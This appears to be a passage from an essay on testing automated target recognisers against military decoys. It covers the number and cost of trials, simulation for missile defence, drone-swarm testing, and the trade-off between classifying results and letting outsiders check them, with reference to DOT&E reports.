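Testers cannot try every ratio of decoys to real targets that an enemy might choose, but they can calculate the precision at any ratio once they have measured the error rates for each kind of object. They need large test raids only to check whether crowding changes those rates.

The number of conditions is a bigger problem. Five types of decoy, each seen by day and by night in clear weather and in rain, make 20 combinations. At 299 trials each, that is 5,980 trials. If moving a dummy and flying a drone over it costs $500 each time, the programme costs about $3 million, roughly the price of one Patriot missile. That is affordable for a recogniser that will guide thousands of shots. Testers can also start with short runs and stop testing any combination in which the recogniser fails early.

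The same reply does not work for missile defence, where every trial requires a rocket and nobody will fly 299 of them. Simulation has to supply most of the trials, and its results depend on how accurately it models the decoy. DOT&E wants these models independently checked and compared with more flight tests. It reports that the checks have sped up but still leave significant gaps. Drone swarms fall in between, since the drones are cheap but a trial needs airspace, radio frequencies and up-to-date copies of enemy models. DOT&E calls for investment in all of these in its chapter on test ranges.

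The army could reasonably object to publishing the results, because an enemy who read that precision falls below 90% at ten inflatables per launcher would know how many to buy. It can instead classify the numbers and still give them to the buyer and to the commanders who use the system. DOT&E already publishes an unclassified chapter on missile defence and sends a fuller assessment through classified channels. If the numbers are classified, however, outsiders cannot check whether the tests were demanding.

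Secrecy does more harm when it keeps results from the testers. The Missile Defense Agency's own analysis of recent combat helped it improve software and identify features missing from its tests. Patriot crews in Ukraine have fought Russian attacks for years, but DOT&E reports that it has no access to the US Army's data on how the system performed there.
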